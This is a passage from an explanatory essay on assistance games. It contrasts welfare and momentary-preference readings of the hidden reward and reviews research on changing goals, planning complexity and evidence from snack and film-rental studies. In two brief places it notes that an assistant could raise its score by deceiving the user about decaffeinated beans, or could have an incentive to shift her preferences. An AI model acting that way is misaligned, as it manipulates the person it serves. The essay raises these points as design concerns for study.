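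Their requirement that the whole sequence of preferences be settled before play begins allows tastes that drift on their own or change with the weather, but it rules out Mira wanting coffee tomorrow because the assistant made such a good one tonight. This kind of change causes the most trouble in the *Overcooked* kitchen, and the requirement becomes less believable the longer the two players live together.

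When θ is redrawn for each task, the distribution it is drawn from stays fixed. An assistant that has seen many houses knows roughly what houses look like, and one that has seen many evenings may know that Mira wants coffee on six out of ten of them. This frequency is a stable and useful fact about her, but an assistant could know it exactly without knowing whether coffee is good for her.

### Irreversible actions under a moving goal

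It seems sensible for an assistant to keep a person's options open if she may want something else tomorrow. For example, an assistant that is sure Mira has finished with coffee can throw away her grinder, but it should put the grinder in a drawer if it expects her to want coffee again. Mayer (2024) tested this intuition in *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, an MIT thesis supervised by Hadfield-Menell. The games were tiny, with two or four places to stand and a goal that moved between them. An irreversible action removed a transition, making a move between two places impossible. Mayer varied how often the goal moved and how well the simulated person played, and counted how often the assistant took irreversible actions.

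Contrary to the intuition, when the person acted at random or only approximately optimally, the assistant took more irreversible actions the more often the goal moved. It rarely took any when the person acted optimally.

The assistant may close routes to keep an unreliable person from wandering off, in which case it would have no reason to close them for someone who never errs. This explains the difference between the two kinds of person better than it explains the effect of a faster-moving goal. Games this small can't establish what an assistant would do in a real house. They do show that telling the assistant that preferences change isn't enough to make it cautious, and that how well the person acts on her preferences may matter as much as how fast they change.

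### Inferring a reward that changes

An assistant that doesn't know the law by which θ_t changes has to learn from behaviour both what the person wants and when it changes. This is impossible if θ_t can take any value at any step, because every choice can then be explained perfectly by supposing that the person wanted exactly that at that moment, and such an explanation predicts nothing about the next choice. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalises this problem. Even a fixed reward is ambiguous, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and when the reward changes, the ambiguity can arise anew at every time step. The paper therefore looks for the sequence of rewards that explains the behaviour with the fewest switches. It gives an algorithm that finds such a sequence in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows manageably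 with the size of the problem, and guarantees that the method tolerates some error when the behaviour comes from a limited sample.

Researchers who study animals have the same problem, since a mouse in a maze gets tired, full or curious. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes an earlier method that treats the animal's reward as a weighted blend of a few maps, each showing how attractive different places in the maze are. The weights change smoothly over time. That method predicted animal behaviour better than its predecessors. The 2023 paper replaces the smooth blend with abrupt switches between reward functions, and reports that these functions are interpretable.

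*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers weights that vary over time, in experiments ranging from a simulated grid to freely moving mice. But inferring reward from behaviour is tractable only where the situations are discrete, so the recovered rewards are checked in the simpler experiments.

All of these methods get an answer by assuming something about how preferences move, either that they switch rarely or that they slide. The assumption does a lot of work, as a week in Mira's kitchen shows. Over six evenings she takes coffee, coffee, coffee, tea, coffee, coffee. She may have wanted coffee throughout and slipped once, or she may have wanted tea on the fourth evening and gone back to coffee on the fifth. Suppose again that wants carry over with probability 0.9 and that the drink she wants is better by 1. The probability of the slip,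 divided by that of the double change, is

e^(−β) × (0.9/0.1)² = 81 e^(−β).

With β = 1, the slip is about 30 times as likely as the change of mind, and with β = 3, about four times as likely. With β = 5, the change of mind is the better explanation by nearly two to one. The assistant could therefore see the same six cups as the choices of a steady person who makes mistakes or of a careful person who changes her mind, depending on how reliable it assumes she is. To tell which, it would need to learn β from another source or ask her.

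### What counts as a change of preference

Even when Mira's choice wasn't a mistake, her preference may not have changed in any interesting sense. Suppose that after a month of coffee she deliberately chooses tea. The following table gives some possible reasons.

| Why she takes the tea | What would bring back the coffee | Where a careful model would record it |
|---|---|---|
| She has learned that the beans she took for decaffeinated are not | Finding out that they were decaffeinated after all | Her beliefs |
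| She has to catch a train at six in the morning | An evening without an early start to follow | The state of the world |
| She has had a miserable day and wants something soothing | A night's sleep | A short-lived part of θ_t, or her mood as part of the state |
| She has gone off the taste | Nothing she could learn, and no ordinary change in her day | θ_t itself |

The assistant sees her reach for the same tin in all four cases, but it should respond differently. If she has misread the packet, it should tell her. If she has a train to catch, it should make the tea and expect her to want coffee tomorrow. It should stop buying beans only in the last case.

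Carroll and colleagues think that a change of mind caused only by new beliefs should generally not count as a change of reward, and that cases such as not wanting breakfast just after eating it are debatable. But they doubt that current methods can tell changes of belief from changes of reward. For example, a method that assumes well-informed, nearly rational choice will conclude that a poor chess player is trying to lose. They therefore define a person's reward function at a given time, informally, as whatever the best available learning method would produce if applied to that person then. This definition accurately describes what a working system has to go on. It also means that whether Mira's preference has changed depends partly on the method. An assistant that can't read her calendar will infer that her preference has changed when one that can would infer that only her situation has.

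Recording Mira's beliefs separately does not make the matter purely technical. If the assistant scores an evening by how good she believes it to be, it can raise its score by telling her that ordinary beans are decaffeinated. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring outcomes as she would if her beliefs were correct. This resembles the informed preferences of the welfare reading, applied to a single evening.

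### Moving the preference into the state

Mira's mood in the table could go either into θ_t or into the state. The same choice is available in general, and it lets us translate one reading into the other. Suppose Mira is in one of two moods at nine o'clock. Coffee is worth 3 to her when she craves it and 1 when she is calm and remembers how badly she sleeps. Tea is worth 2 in either mood.

| Mood at nine | Coffee | Tea |
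|---|---|---|
| Craving | 3 | 2 |
| Calm | 1 | 2 |

On the momentary-preference reading, each row is a reward function, and Mira moves between them according to the law of change. We can equally well treat the whole table as a single fixed reward function of her mood and her drink. The state then becomes (s_t, θ_t), which combines the contents of the cupboard with her mood, and the law of change becomes part of the state's transition rule. Every sequence of evenings receives the same total reward as before, so the best policies are the same too. The assistant still can't see her mood and has to infer it.

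A defender of the welfare reading used this move to keep θ fixed while Mira's sleep got worse with age. Carroll and colleagues explain in an appendix why it does not resolve the dispute, even though it can turn any changing reward into a fixed reward on a larger state.

At two in the morning, Mira is lying awake, calm again. If someone asks her now what a coffee at nine is worth to a person who craves one, she gives the second row's value of 1 and says tea would have been better. The cell for coffee while craving contains a 3 only because the table uses the judgement she made at the time. If it contained a 1 instead, the reward would be just as fixed and defined on the same enlarged state, but the best policy would change from making coffee whenever she craves it to making tea every evening. With the average of the two judgements in that cell, the drinks tie.

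Each step in the enlarged model contains both θ_t and θ_{t+1}, which may assign different rewards to that step. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to understand the model. The first is that the designer is implicitly meant to use θ_t. This amounts to choosing one particular objective, in which each moment is judged by the preference held at that moment, and no reason is given for ignoring θ_{t+1}. The second is that the choice is left open, so the designer still has to make it. They prefer to keep θ separate from the state because the separate notation can express a judgement made from a state of mind the person is not in. For example, someone who is thinking clearly may strongly object to a future in which a machine keeps her contentedly deceived, although she would have no complaints once she was there.

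They also prove a theorem that limits what the translation can show. For any way of scoring a complete history of events and preferences, there is an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward that has exactly the same optimal policies. This process stores the entire history in its state and gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is the score. A rule that counts only Mira's preferences at nine therefore has a fixed reward, and so does a rule that counts only her preferences at two. The existence of a fixed reward is no evidence that a rule counts the right preferences.

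The two readings can share a notation and still give different numbers for the top left cell. The momentary-preference reading bases the number on what Mira wants at a particular time, which has to be specified, while the welfare reading bases it on a theory of what is good for her. A hedonist, for example, would calculate it from the pleasure of the coffee and the misery of lying awake, so neither Mira's craving nor her later regret would by itself determine the number.

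## How hard the best policy is to find and follow under each reading

Hadfield-Menell's remark to Filan that the welfare reading makes the policy complex could mean any of three things. The person's policy may be complicated, so that Mira has a lot to consider before she reaches for a tin. The assistant may have a lot to keep track of while it plays. Or a computer may need a very long time to find the best pair of policies. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a good code for two coffee tins may take a long search to find but be short enough to write on a slip of paper.

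### The game as one planning problem

When two players each make private observations and must account for each other's plans, their planning problem is NEXP-complete in general, which means that every algorithm that solves all cases needs at least exponential time. Assistance games are easier because only one player has private information, and she learns all of it at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a decision rule, which lists what to do for each possible value of θ. The person looks up her own θ and acts. If Mira is either a coffee lover or a tea lover and can take either drink, there are four possible rules. One is "coffee lovers take the coffee, tea lovers take the tea", and another has both take the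 tea. The coordinator is a single planner with a hidden quantity to infer, so its problem is a POMDP. This POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same score.

This also explains why the assistant's belief can replace the whole history. What happens from now on depends on the current state, θ and future instructions. The past matters only as evidence about θ, and the belief already contains that evidence. If the assistant thinks it 73 per cent likely that Mira is a coffee lover, the best course of action is the same whether it reached that belief after a single coffee or after eleven coffees and ten teas.

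The drawback is the number of instructions. A decision rule picks one of |A_P| actions for each of |Θ| values, so there are |A_P|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator chooses among

|A_P|^|Θ| × |A_A|

instructions at every step. If each player has three actions, that is 27 instructions for two values of θ, 177,147 for ten, and about 10^48 for a hundred.

### Letting the person work out her own move

Malik and colleagues got rid of the decision rules. A plan for the assistant consists of an action now and a follow-up plan for each thing the person might do. Once the planner has such a plan in hand, it doesn't need to try every rule for the person. She knows both the state and θ, so the planner can simply calculate her best reply. In their method, the value of a plan σ that begins with action a_A is

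V_σ(s, θ) = R_θ(s) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, a_P, a_A) × V_σ(a_P)(s′, θ),

where the maximum is over the person's actions a_P, the sum runs over the next states s′, and σ(a_P) is the follow-up plan after a_P. The planner now chooses among only |A_A| actions per step. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each step of the calculation is cheaper by a factor of |A_P|^|Θ|. If the person is noisy, an average weighted by her choice probabilities replaces the maximum.

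The new method was compared with an older one on a cooking game in which each player adds an ingredient or does nothing, and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds.

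The new method coped much less well with extra ingredients than with extra recipes because the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of actions. If the assistant and the person each have three actions, the assistant has 3 plans for a one-step game. For two steps it has 3 × 3³ = 81, because it needs a follow-up for each of the person's three actions. For three steps it has 3 × 81³, or about 1.6 million. Planners discard plans that are never the best, but the growth with the number of actions and the length of the game is still severe, so larger games need approximate methods. Malik and colleagues adapted some of these as well, and solved a game with about 10^10 states.

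Their solutions also show that, to follow the best policy, the person has to know how the assistant will interpret each action she might take. In one game she wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the assistant starts with the meat. She then adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a move if she were cooking alone, but here adding any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the assistant about which dish she wants.

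Much of the benefit depends on the person following the teaching policy. When the simulated person cooked as if alone and the assistant expected this, the pair failed to make the right dish up to half the time. In a further test with four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the person followed the teaching policy, even noisily. When she did not teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40 per cent if she was not. So the need to teach can by itself make the best policy hard to follow, even when θ is a recipe the person knows perfectly and no question of welfare arises.

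### Taking the person's policy as given

A designer can spare the person this work by treating her behaviour as part of the environment and planning only for the assistant, as Fern and colleagues do. They proved that the assistant's planning problem is still PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable result. This makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and few computer scientists expect one.

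Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, describe an easier case, in which the person accepts the assistant's action when it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise. Even an assistant that never plans ahead to gather information then makes few mistakes. Suppose each goal determines which next step would help, and the person takes this step herself whenever the assistant gets it wrong. The assistant always offers the step that is most likely to be right. If it is wrong, the goals that fit her actual step had at most half the probability, because the goals that fit the offered step had at least as much. Each mistake therefore eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. The true goal is never eliminated, so if its prior probability was p, the assistant makes at most log₂(1/p) mistakes. With 16 equally likely goals, that is four mistakes,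 however long the game lasts.

This argument works only if θ is fixed. If the person changes her goal, the assistant may have already eliminated the new one. Even if she announces each change so that the assistant can start over, it can make another four mistakes with each new goal, so the total can grow with the number of changes.

Laidlaw and colleagues also take the person's policy as given, in their Minecraft game with about 10^400 possible houses. Even the logarithm of that number is too large to help if all houses are equally likely, since log₂ of 10^400 is about 1,329 and a lone builder places or breaks only about 200 blocks. The houses resemble each other, which makes the problem easier, but each wrong block loses a point.

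The first attempt used proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error, and failed. Early in training, most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it most easily learns to build nothing. Even the best of several modified versions built only 7 per cent of the house.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and can tell who is winning. An assistant isn't told what the person will do next or what counts as success, so AssistanceZero's network predicts both from the history of play. The network also suggests an action and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. The search uses these predictions to simulate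 continuations, and training moves the network's suggestions towards the actions the search selected. The trained assistant built 27 per cent of the house. It did equally well with the search switched off, so the network had learned what the search had found.

AssistanceZero can handle so many goals largely because its network predicts the block type at each position in the grid instead of storing a probability for each house. With 1,100 positions and ten block types, this takes 11,000 numbers. These are enough to calculate the expected reward for placing a block, because the reward is a sum over positions and each position's term depends only on the block there. The coordinator's method would need a decision rule with 10^400 entries.

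The other simplification is that the algorithm finds the best response to a model of a builder, not the best pair of policies. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models and chose one that combines imitation of recorded players with planning, so the assistant needs no special teaching from the people it helps. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, players rated the assistant 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This is impressive for a game of this size. It shows that the assistant's half can be solved approximately, but leaves open how much better a pair could do if the person also played her best policy.

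### Settling the goal in one step

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac take the opposite approach in their July 2026 paper, keeping the teaching but reducing the planning. Their method assumes that the person's next action will remove all uncertainty about θ, after which the two players can plan as if both knew it. The assistant then only has to decide how to interpret that one action. The method starts with a person who acts as if alone, then considers a naive assistant that interprets her that way, then a person who anticipates the naive assistant, and finally the assistant it actually uses, which expects her to do so.

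In the building game, for example, shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 for A.

1. If the person puts a block at the side, the naive assistant raises the probability of A to one third. It still leans towards B, so it usually puts its own block on top. With β = 1 for its own choices, it puts the block at the side 34 per cent of the time.
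2. If she puts a block on top, the naive assistant is certain of B. It puts its own block at the side 88 per cent of the time.
3. A person who wants B therefore expects 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 points if she starts at the side and 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 if she starts on top. Alone she would have been indifferent, but now she starts on top.
4. A person who wants A still starts at the side, where she expects 0.68 points instead of −0.24.
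5. The final assistant knows all this, so it takes a block at the side to mean A and completes that shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this procedure solves the full game exactly if every goal has signals that no other goal shares and using them doesn't reduce the person's reward. The computation then grows only with |Θ| × |A_P| × |A_A|, so solving the game is about as easy as planning with a known goal.

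The first condition is hard to meet because the person needs at least as many actions as there are goals. Two placements are enough for two shapes, but Mira cannot single out one of a thousand welfare functions by choosing between coffee and tea. The proof also assumes that the person chooses almost perfectly. In the example, the person who wants B prefers the top by 0.44 points, and with β = 3 she would start there about 79 per cent of the time. If the naive assistant she anticipates is more reliable, with β = 5, her preference shrinks to 0.07 points and she starts on top only 55 per cent of the time, so the assistant learns very little from her choice.

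### How large a welfare function makes Θ

Most of these difficulties depend on how many values θ can take. A handful may be enough if θ describes what Mira wants to drink tonight, but if it describes her welfare, it has to cover everything that makes her life go well. Suppose a simple welfare function gives one of five weights to each of twenty aspects of her life, such as sleep, friendship and the pleasure of coffee. θ then has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible values, and each further aspect multiplies that number by five.

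A kitchen assistant doesn't need to tell all of these apart, because it only has to learn the part of Mira's welfare that drinks affect. If three of the twenty aspects bear on drinks, 125 values are left. But that number grows as the assistant becomes able to do more. An assistant that also books Mira's holidays has to know how much she values travel.

Treating each aspect separately could also help, as treating each position separately did in Minecraft. Twenty aspects with five possible weights each need only 100 probabilities. This approximation is rougher for welfare than for houses, because Mira's choices mostly reveal how she trades one aspect off against another. If she takes the coffee, she may care a lot about coffee or very little about sleep, so the assistant's beliefs about the two weights should be linked. On some theories of welfare, the reward is not a sum over aspects. If pleasure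 is worth less when it rests on a deception, for example, the assistant can't value it without looking at the rest of her life.

The game also lasts longer if the reward stands for welfare. A game about what Mira wants this evening can end when she finishes her cup, but her welfare depends on how she sleeps and perhaps on whether a nightly coffee becomes a habit that lasts for years. In the earlier count, going from three steps to four raises the number of plans from 1.6 million to about 10^19, so a planner has to approximate long before the game covers a lifetime.

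### Evidence that goes stale

A fixed θ makes the problem larger, but evidence about it never goes out of date. The assistant in the earlier example begins undecided between coffee and tea and watches Mira, who picks the drink she wants 73 per cent of the time. If θ is fixed, each coffee she picks multiplies the odds that she wants coffee by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.70. After three coffees in a row, the odds are 2.70³, or roughly 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95 per cent. The probability approaches 100 per cent as the run continues.

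Now suppose that her want has a 10 per cent chance of changing between one evening and the next. If the assistant ended last night with a probability p that she wanted coffee, its forecast for tonight is

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

and when she takes coffee again, the forecast becomes

new p = 0.73q / (0.73q + 0.27(1 − q)).

After the first coffee p is 0.73, so the forecast for the second evening is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.684. A second coffee raises this to 0.854. The forecast for the third evening is then 0.783, and a third coffee raises it to 0.907.

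| Coffees in a row | Probability that she wants coffee, θ fixed | Probability that she wants coffee, 10 per cent chance of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 85.4% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 90.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 93.9% |

The last column levels off where the night's loss of certainty exactly cancels what the next coffee adds. Setting new p equal to p gives

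0.368p² − 0.268p − 0.073 = 0,

and the positive solution is p = 0.939, which is the source of the 94 per cent limit mentioned earlier.

The two assistants also react differently to a surprise. If Mira takes tea after ten coffees, the assistant that assumes a fixed θ is still 99.99 per cent sure that she is a coffee drinker, while the one that allows for change drops to 68 per cent. The drop is correct because her older choices are now much weaker evidence of what she prefers.

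A changing want doesn't require the assistant to remember more, though. It still needs one probability for each value of θ, plus the forecasting step. The coordinator argument also still holds, provided that what Mira wants next follows a known law and depends only on what she wants now, the state of the world and what the players do. Her current want is then the only part of her secret that matters, so the change alone doesn't add to the planning problem's |S| × |Θ| hidden states. In the formula of Malik and colleagues, the planner only has to average the follow-up value over the wants she might have next.

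The problem is harder if the designer doesn't know the law that governs how the person's wants change, because the assistant then has to estimate it from the person's noisy choices. The law consists of two switching probabilities when there are two possible wants and 90 when there are ten, even if the players' actions don't affect them.

### Few signals and many preferences

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid the need for a law, because their rounds of one action and one response allow any sequence of preferences fixed in advance. With an action for every preference and a response for every action, there are

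|A_P|^|Θ| × |A_A|^|A_P|

pairs of policies. With ten preferences, two actions for the person and five responses, that is 2^10 × 5², or 25,600.

Concentrating on the assistant's policy simplifies the search. The policy assigns one response to each action the person can take, and she then picks the action that suits her best. The designer has to choose which responses to offer, and each additional response helps less the more the policy already offers. This property, called submodularity, makes it possible to find a fairly good policy quickly.

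Suppose Mira can put out a red tin or a green one, and six different wants are equally common. The assistant knows three recipes. The first satisfies wants 1 to 3, the second satisfies wants 4 to 6, and the third satisfies wants 2 to 5. A designer who starts with the most useful recipe picks the third, which covers four wants. Adding either of the others covers only one more, for five out of six. Assigning the first recipe to the red tin and the second to the green one would have covered all six. The best combination is easy to find with three recipes, but very hard to find with thousands of recipes and dozens of tins.

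Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that let the two players learn such a code as they go. In the long run the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence. Their total shortfall from this 63 per cent level over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so they need sixteen times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall per round. If they agree beforehand on a code for the person to announce a new policy to the assistant, the total grows only as T^(1/2), and four times as many rounds are enough. This rate is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

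The paper also contains a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63 per cent unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

This difficulty comes from having too few signals for the number of preferences, not from the preferences changing. The proof uses games in which preferences come from a fixed distribution and the person's action serves only as a signal. A single round of such a game is an ordinary assistance game in which chance draws θ once. If Mira had a separate tin for each of her six wants, the assistant could look up the best recipe for each one without any search.

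Change in θ matters differently, because it limits how long a message about θ can be. If θ is fixed, Mira can spread her message over many evenings. With two tins to choose from, her choices can distinguish two values of θ in one evening, four in two evenings, and all 95 trillion welfare functions in 47. If she wants something new every evening, she has to convey it with a single choice of tin. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under one fixed preference to later work.

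The figure of 47 evenings depends on the assumption that Mira knows her welfare function, doesn't mind what she drinks in the meantime, and shares a code with the assistant. Hadfield-Menell discussed such codes with Filan. Someone moving through a maze could ignore the maze and use left and right turns to spell out her preferences in binary. She could convey almost anything this way, but if the assistant misread the turns, it might behave arbitrarily badly. Someone who just does what she likes conveys less, but her mistakes do less harm.

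The learning algorithms also give the person a harder job than the assistant. The assistant runs a separate learning routine for each of the person's actions, and only needs to know its own possible responses and see the rewards. The person has to run the joint optimisation on the record of her own past preferences and then follow her half of the resulting policy, changing it only rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt. Nobody does this in an everyday task like making coffee, so the guarantee is weak evidence about a machine and a person, though it is good evidence that two machines could learn to cooperate in this way.

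It also fails if preferences can react to play. In the games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use to show this, the assistant has to name the person's preference, and she has one signal fewer than there are preferences. Nature sees the history and knows how the players randomise, though not how their choices will turn out. Because the players randomise independently, there is always some preference that they will communicate correctly at most half the time, and nature picks that one. Yet for any sequence of N preferences, some fixed code would have been right at least (N − 1)/N of the time, by giving up only on the rarest. The players therefore lose at least

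(N − 1)/N − 1/2 = (N − 2)/(2N)

per round compared with that code, and they never catch up. With three preferences the loss is one sixth, and with ten it is 0.4. From five preferences on, half the rounds is less than even 63 per cent of what the fixed code earns, so the weaker guarantee fails too.

This is a worst case. Mira's tastes may change in response to what the assistant serves her, but they don't change specifically to make the pair's next choice wrong. If they change according to a known law, the POMDP method still applies, although the assistant may then have an incentive to change what she wants. The result still rules out a guarantee that holds however her tastes change.

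### Which reading is harder

The person's policy is harder to follow on the welfare reading. Mira has to work out which drink serves a function that covers her whole life, whereas on the momentary-preference reading she mostly has to notice what she wants. A fixed θ also gives her more reason to teach. Suppose she could tell the assistant tonight exactly which drink she prefers, and it would learn nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per evening, the lesson is worth 100 times its first-evening benefit if her preference is permanent. If the preference has a 10 per cent chance of changing each night, the lesson is worth only about 5 times that benefit, so she has less reason to do anything other than take the drink she wants.

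If the hidden reward stands for the person's welfare, the assistant needs a much larger belief, but can keep adding to it. Under the standard assumptions about behaviour, it can eventually become nearly certain of anything that affects her choices. If the reward stands for her momentary preference, the assistant may need only a few probabilities, but it has to keep re-estimating them for as long as it works for her. It therefore always remains less certain of what she wants on a given night than it could become under the welfare reading.

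Finding the best pair of policies usually takes more computation on the welfare reading, because Θ is larger and the consequences reach further into the future. The extra computation does not come from θ staying fixed. Planning for a momentary preference with thousands of possible values and only two signals is harder than planning for a fixed θ that represents only whether Mira prefers coffee or tea. The momentary-preference reading also loses much of its advantage if tonight's coffee affects what she will want next year, because the assistant then has to plan for that year.

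Hadfield-Menell's remark is therefore most plausible as a claim about the person's policy or about computation. The computational difficulty is easier to work around, since approximate planners already handle some very large goal spaces, but a faster planner does not help Mira work out which drink is better for her life.

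## Whether people act on the hidden reward

Everything the assistant learns about θ depends on its model of the person's behaviour. The standard model assumes that she knows θ and chooses well by it, with some random error. She may also choose partly to inform the assistant.

| Assumption | If θ is her welfare | If θ is what she wants now |
|---|---|---|
| She knows θ | She can tell what a nightly coffee does to her life | She can tell whether she wants coffee tonight |
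| She chooses noisily well by θ | She usually takes the drink that is better for her | She usually takes the drink she wants |
| She may choose in order to inform the assistant | She picks a drink to show what is good for her in the long run | She picks a drink to show what she is in the mood for |

The right-hand column is easier to believe, and most of the evidence agrees, although people fail some of the conditions in it too.

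### Eight coffees in ten evenings

Suppose that coffee is worth either +1 or −1 to Mira, that tea is worth 0, and that the assistant starts with even odds between the two values and assumes β = 1. As before, she then takes the better drink 73 per cent of the time, so each coffee multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by e, and each tea divides them by e. After eight coffees and two teas the odds are

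e^8 / e^2 = e^6 ≈ 403 to 1,

and the assistant is 99.8 per cent sure that coffee is good for her.

This is a fair conclusion about cravings. "Worth +1" then means that at nine in the evening she usually wants coffee more than tea. Someone who usually wanted tea would be unlikely to take coffee eight times in ten. Her wants may change, so the figure describes only these evenings. But craving coffee is largely a tendency to reach for it, so inferring the craving from her behaviour requires little further assumption.

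As a conclusion about welfare, the same number depends on the assumption that Mira would take coffee on only 27 per cent of evenings if it were bad for her. If she craves coffee either way and would still take it on 70 per cent of evenings, each coffee multiplies the odds that it is good for her by only 0.73/0.70, and each tea multiplies them by 0.27/0.30. The ten evenings then leave the odds at about 1.1 to 1. She might even take coffee more often if it were bad for her, perhaps because the people who sleep worst after coffee also crave it most the next day. If she would take it on 80 per cent of evenings in that case, the odds come to about 0.9 to 1, and her ten choices, eight of them coffee, are weak evidence that coffee is bad for her.

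Even a small doubt of this kind greatly weakens what the assistant can conclude from Mira's choices. Suppose it puts 90 per cent on the standard account and 10 per cent on a craving account, in which she takes coffee four evenings out of five whatever it does to her. The same ten evenings now give odds of about 9 to 1 instead of 403 to 1. Watching her for longer widens the gap between this assistant and one with no doubts. After a hundred evenings with eighty coffees, the assistant with no doubts has reached odds of e^60 to 1, while the other has fallen to about 3.5 to 1. This is because the craving account predicts a rate of 80 per cent slightly better than the standard account does, and under the craving account her choices are no evidence about her welfare.

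### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Psychologists have measured how much people's choices depend on when they make them. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees at their workplaces in Amsterdam. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later. On the day, the experimenters asked again what the person wanted, without mentioning the first choice. They varied hunger by coming either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told people in advance what time of day the snack would arrive.

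| When choosing ahead | When the snack arrives | Chose unhealthy a week ahead | Of those who had chosen fruit, switched to unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 56% | 82% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 44% | 69% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 26% | 62% |

Across all four groups, about half the people chose an unhealthy snack in advance, but about five in six took one on the day. Hardly anyone switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit.

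The advance choices are evidence of how well people can predict their own wants. Among those whose snack would arrive just after lunch, 44 per cent chose an unhealthy one if they were hungry when asked, and 26 per cent if they were not. Hunger today can't affect how good a chocolate bar will taste next week, so people were partly projecting today's appetite onto a day when they wouldn't have it. Those who expected to be hungry when the snack came also chose unhealthy snacks more often, so their forecasts reflected both future and present wants. Read and van Leeuwen also describe an experiment in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they could not foresee how curious they would become.

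This problem is limited if the hidden reward stands for momentary preference. Mira has to know at nine o'clock what she wants at nine o'clock, and nothing in these results suggests that she doesn't. But in the Boltzmann formula, an action's value includes all the reward that follows it. The assistant's model is wrong if it assumes that Mira accurately forecasts next week's cravings when she buys next week's groceries. The momentary reading is most credible when a choice has its consequences soon afterward, as with a drink.

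The switches are harder to explain on the welfare reading. The people in the bottom row had just eaten on both occasions, so when they chose in advance they could judge from their current appetite how hungry they would be a week later. Ignorance of their future hunger can't explain why 26 per cent of them chose an unhealthy snack in advance and about 70 per cent took one on the day. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, in that they were willing to demand self-control of themselves later but not now.

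An assistant that treated this group as a single Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 would conclude from the advance choices that an unhealthy snack is worth 1.05 less than fruit, since ln(0.26/0.74) = −1.05. It would conclude from the choices on the day that the same snack is worth 0.85 more. The formula can't produce both results from one fixed θ, and changing β doesn't help, because for any positive β the person must choose the better option more than half the time. A designer who wants to keep a fixed θ has to model the person with a different policy, for instance one that overweights immediate rewards.

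### Why an advance choice is not simply welfare

A choice made in advance can be a worse guide to what is good for a person than one made on the day, even if cravings influence the later choice. In the snack experiment, hunger affected the advance choices too. People also make errors specific to choosing ahead. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, found that people who choose several future items at once pick more variety than they do when they choose each item just before consuming it. If Mira orders seven different teas on Sunday, she may find by Thursday that she would have been happier with her usual one all week. An assistant that deferred to the order would then be acting on her mistaken forecast.

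*Repenting Hyperopia* proposes that people increasingly regret having resisted temptation as time passes, and that excessive farsightedness can also be harmful in the long run. Later regret isn't a perfect guide to welfare either, but the proposal counts against a rule that always favors resisting temptation.

People's film choices show the same conflict between worthy and enjoyable options. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999), people choosing something to watch immediately favoured undemanding films more than people choosing for a later day did. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, using four months of records from an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers. The 4,474 customers in the study rented 101,545 discs and could keep up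 to three at a time for as long as they liked. A separate panel rated 500 of the films on how much people feel they should watch them and how much people want to.

Customers kept the worthy films longer than the enjoyable ones. When a customer rented a worthier film followed by a more enjoyable one, the probability that she would return them in the opposite order rose by 1.3 per cent, from a baseline rate of 12 per cent. The difference in holding times shrank as customers gained experience with the service. Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that customers were learning to correct a mistake, although it can be sensible to keep a three-hour documentary until a free evening. The effect on the order of returns is very small, so choices on the spot can consistently favour immediate pleasure without differing greatly from choices made ahead. An assistant could not assume that the gap is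 the same size for films as for snacks.

### Feeds and flattering answers

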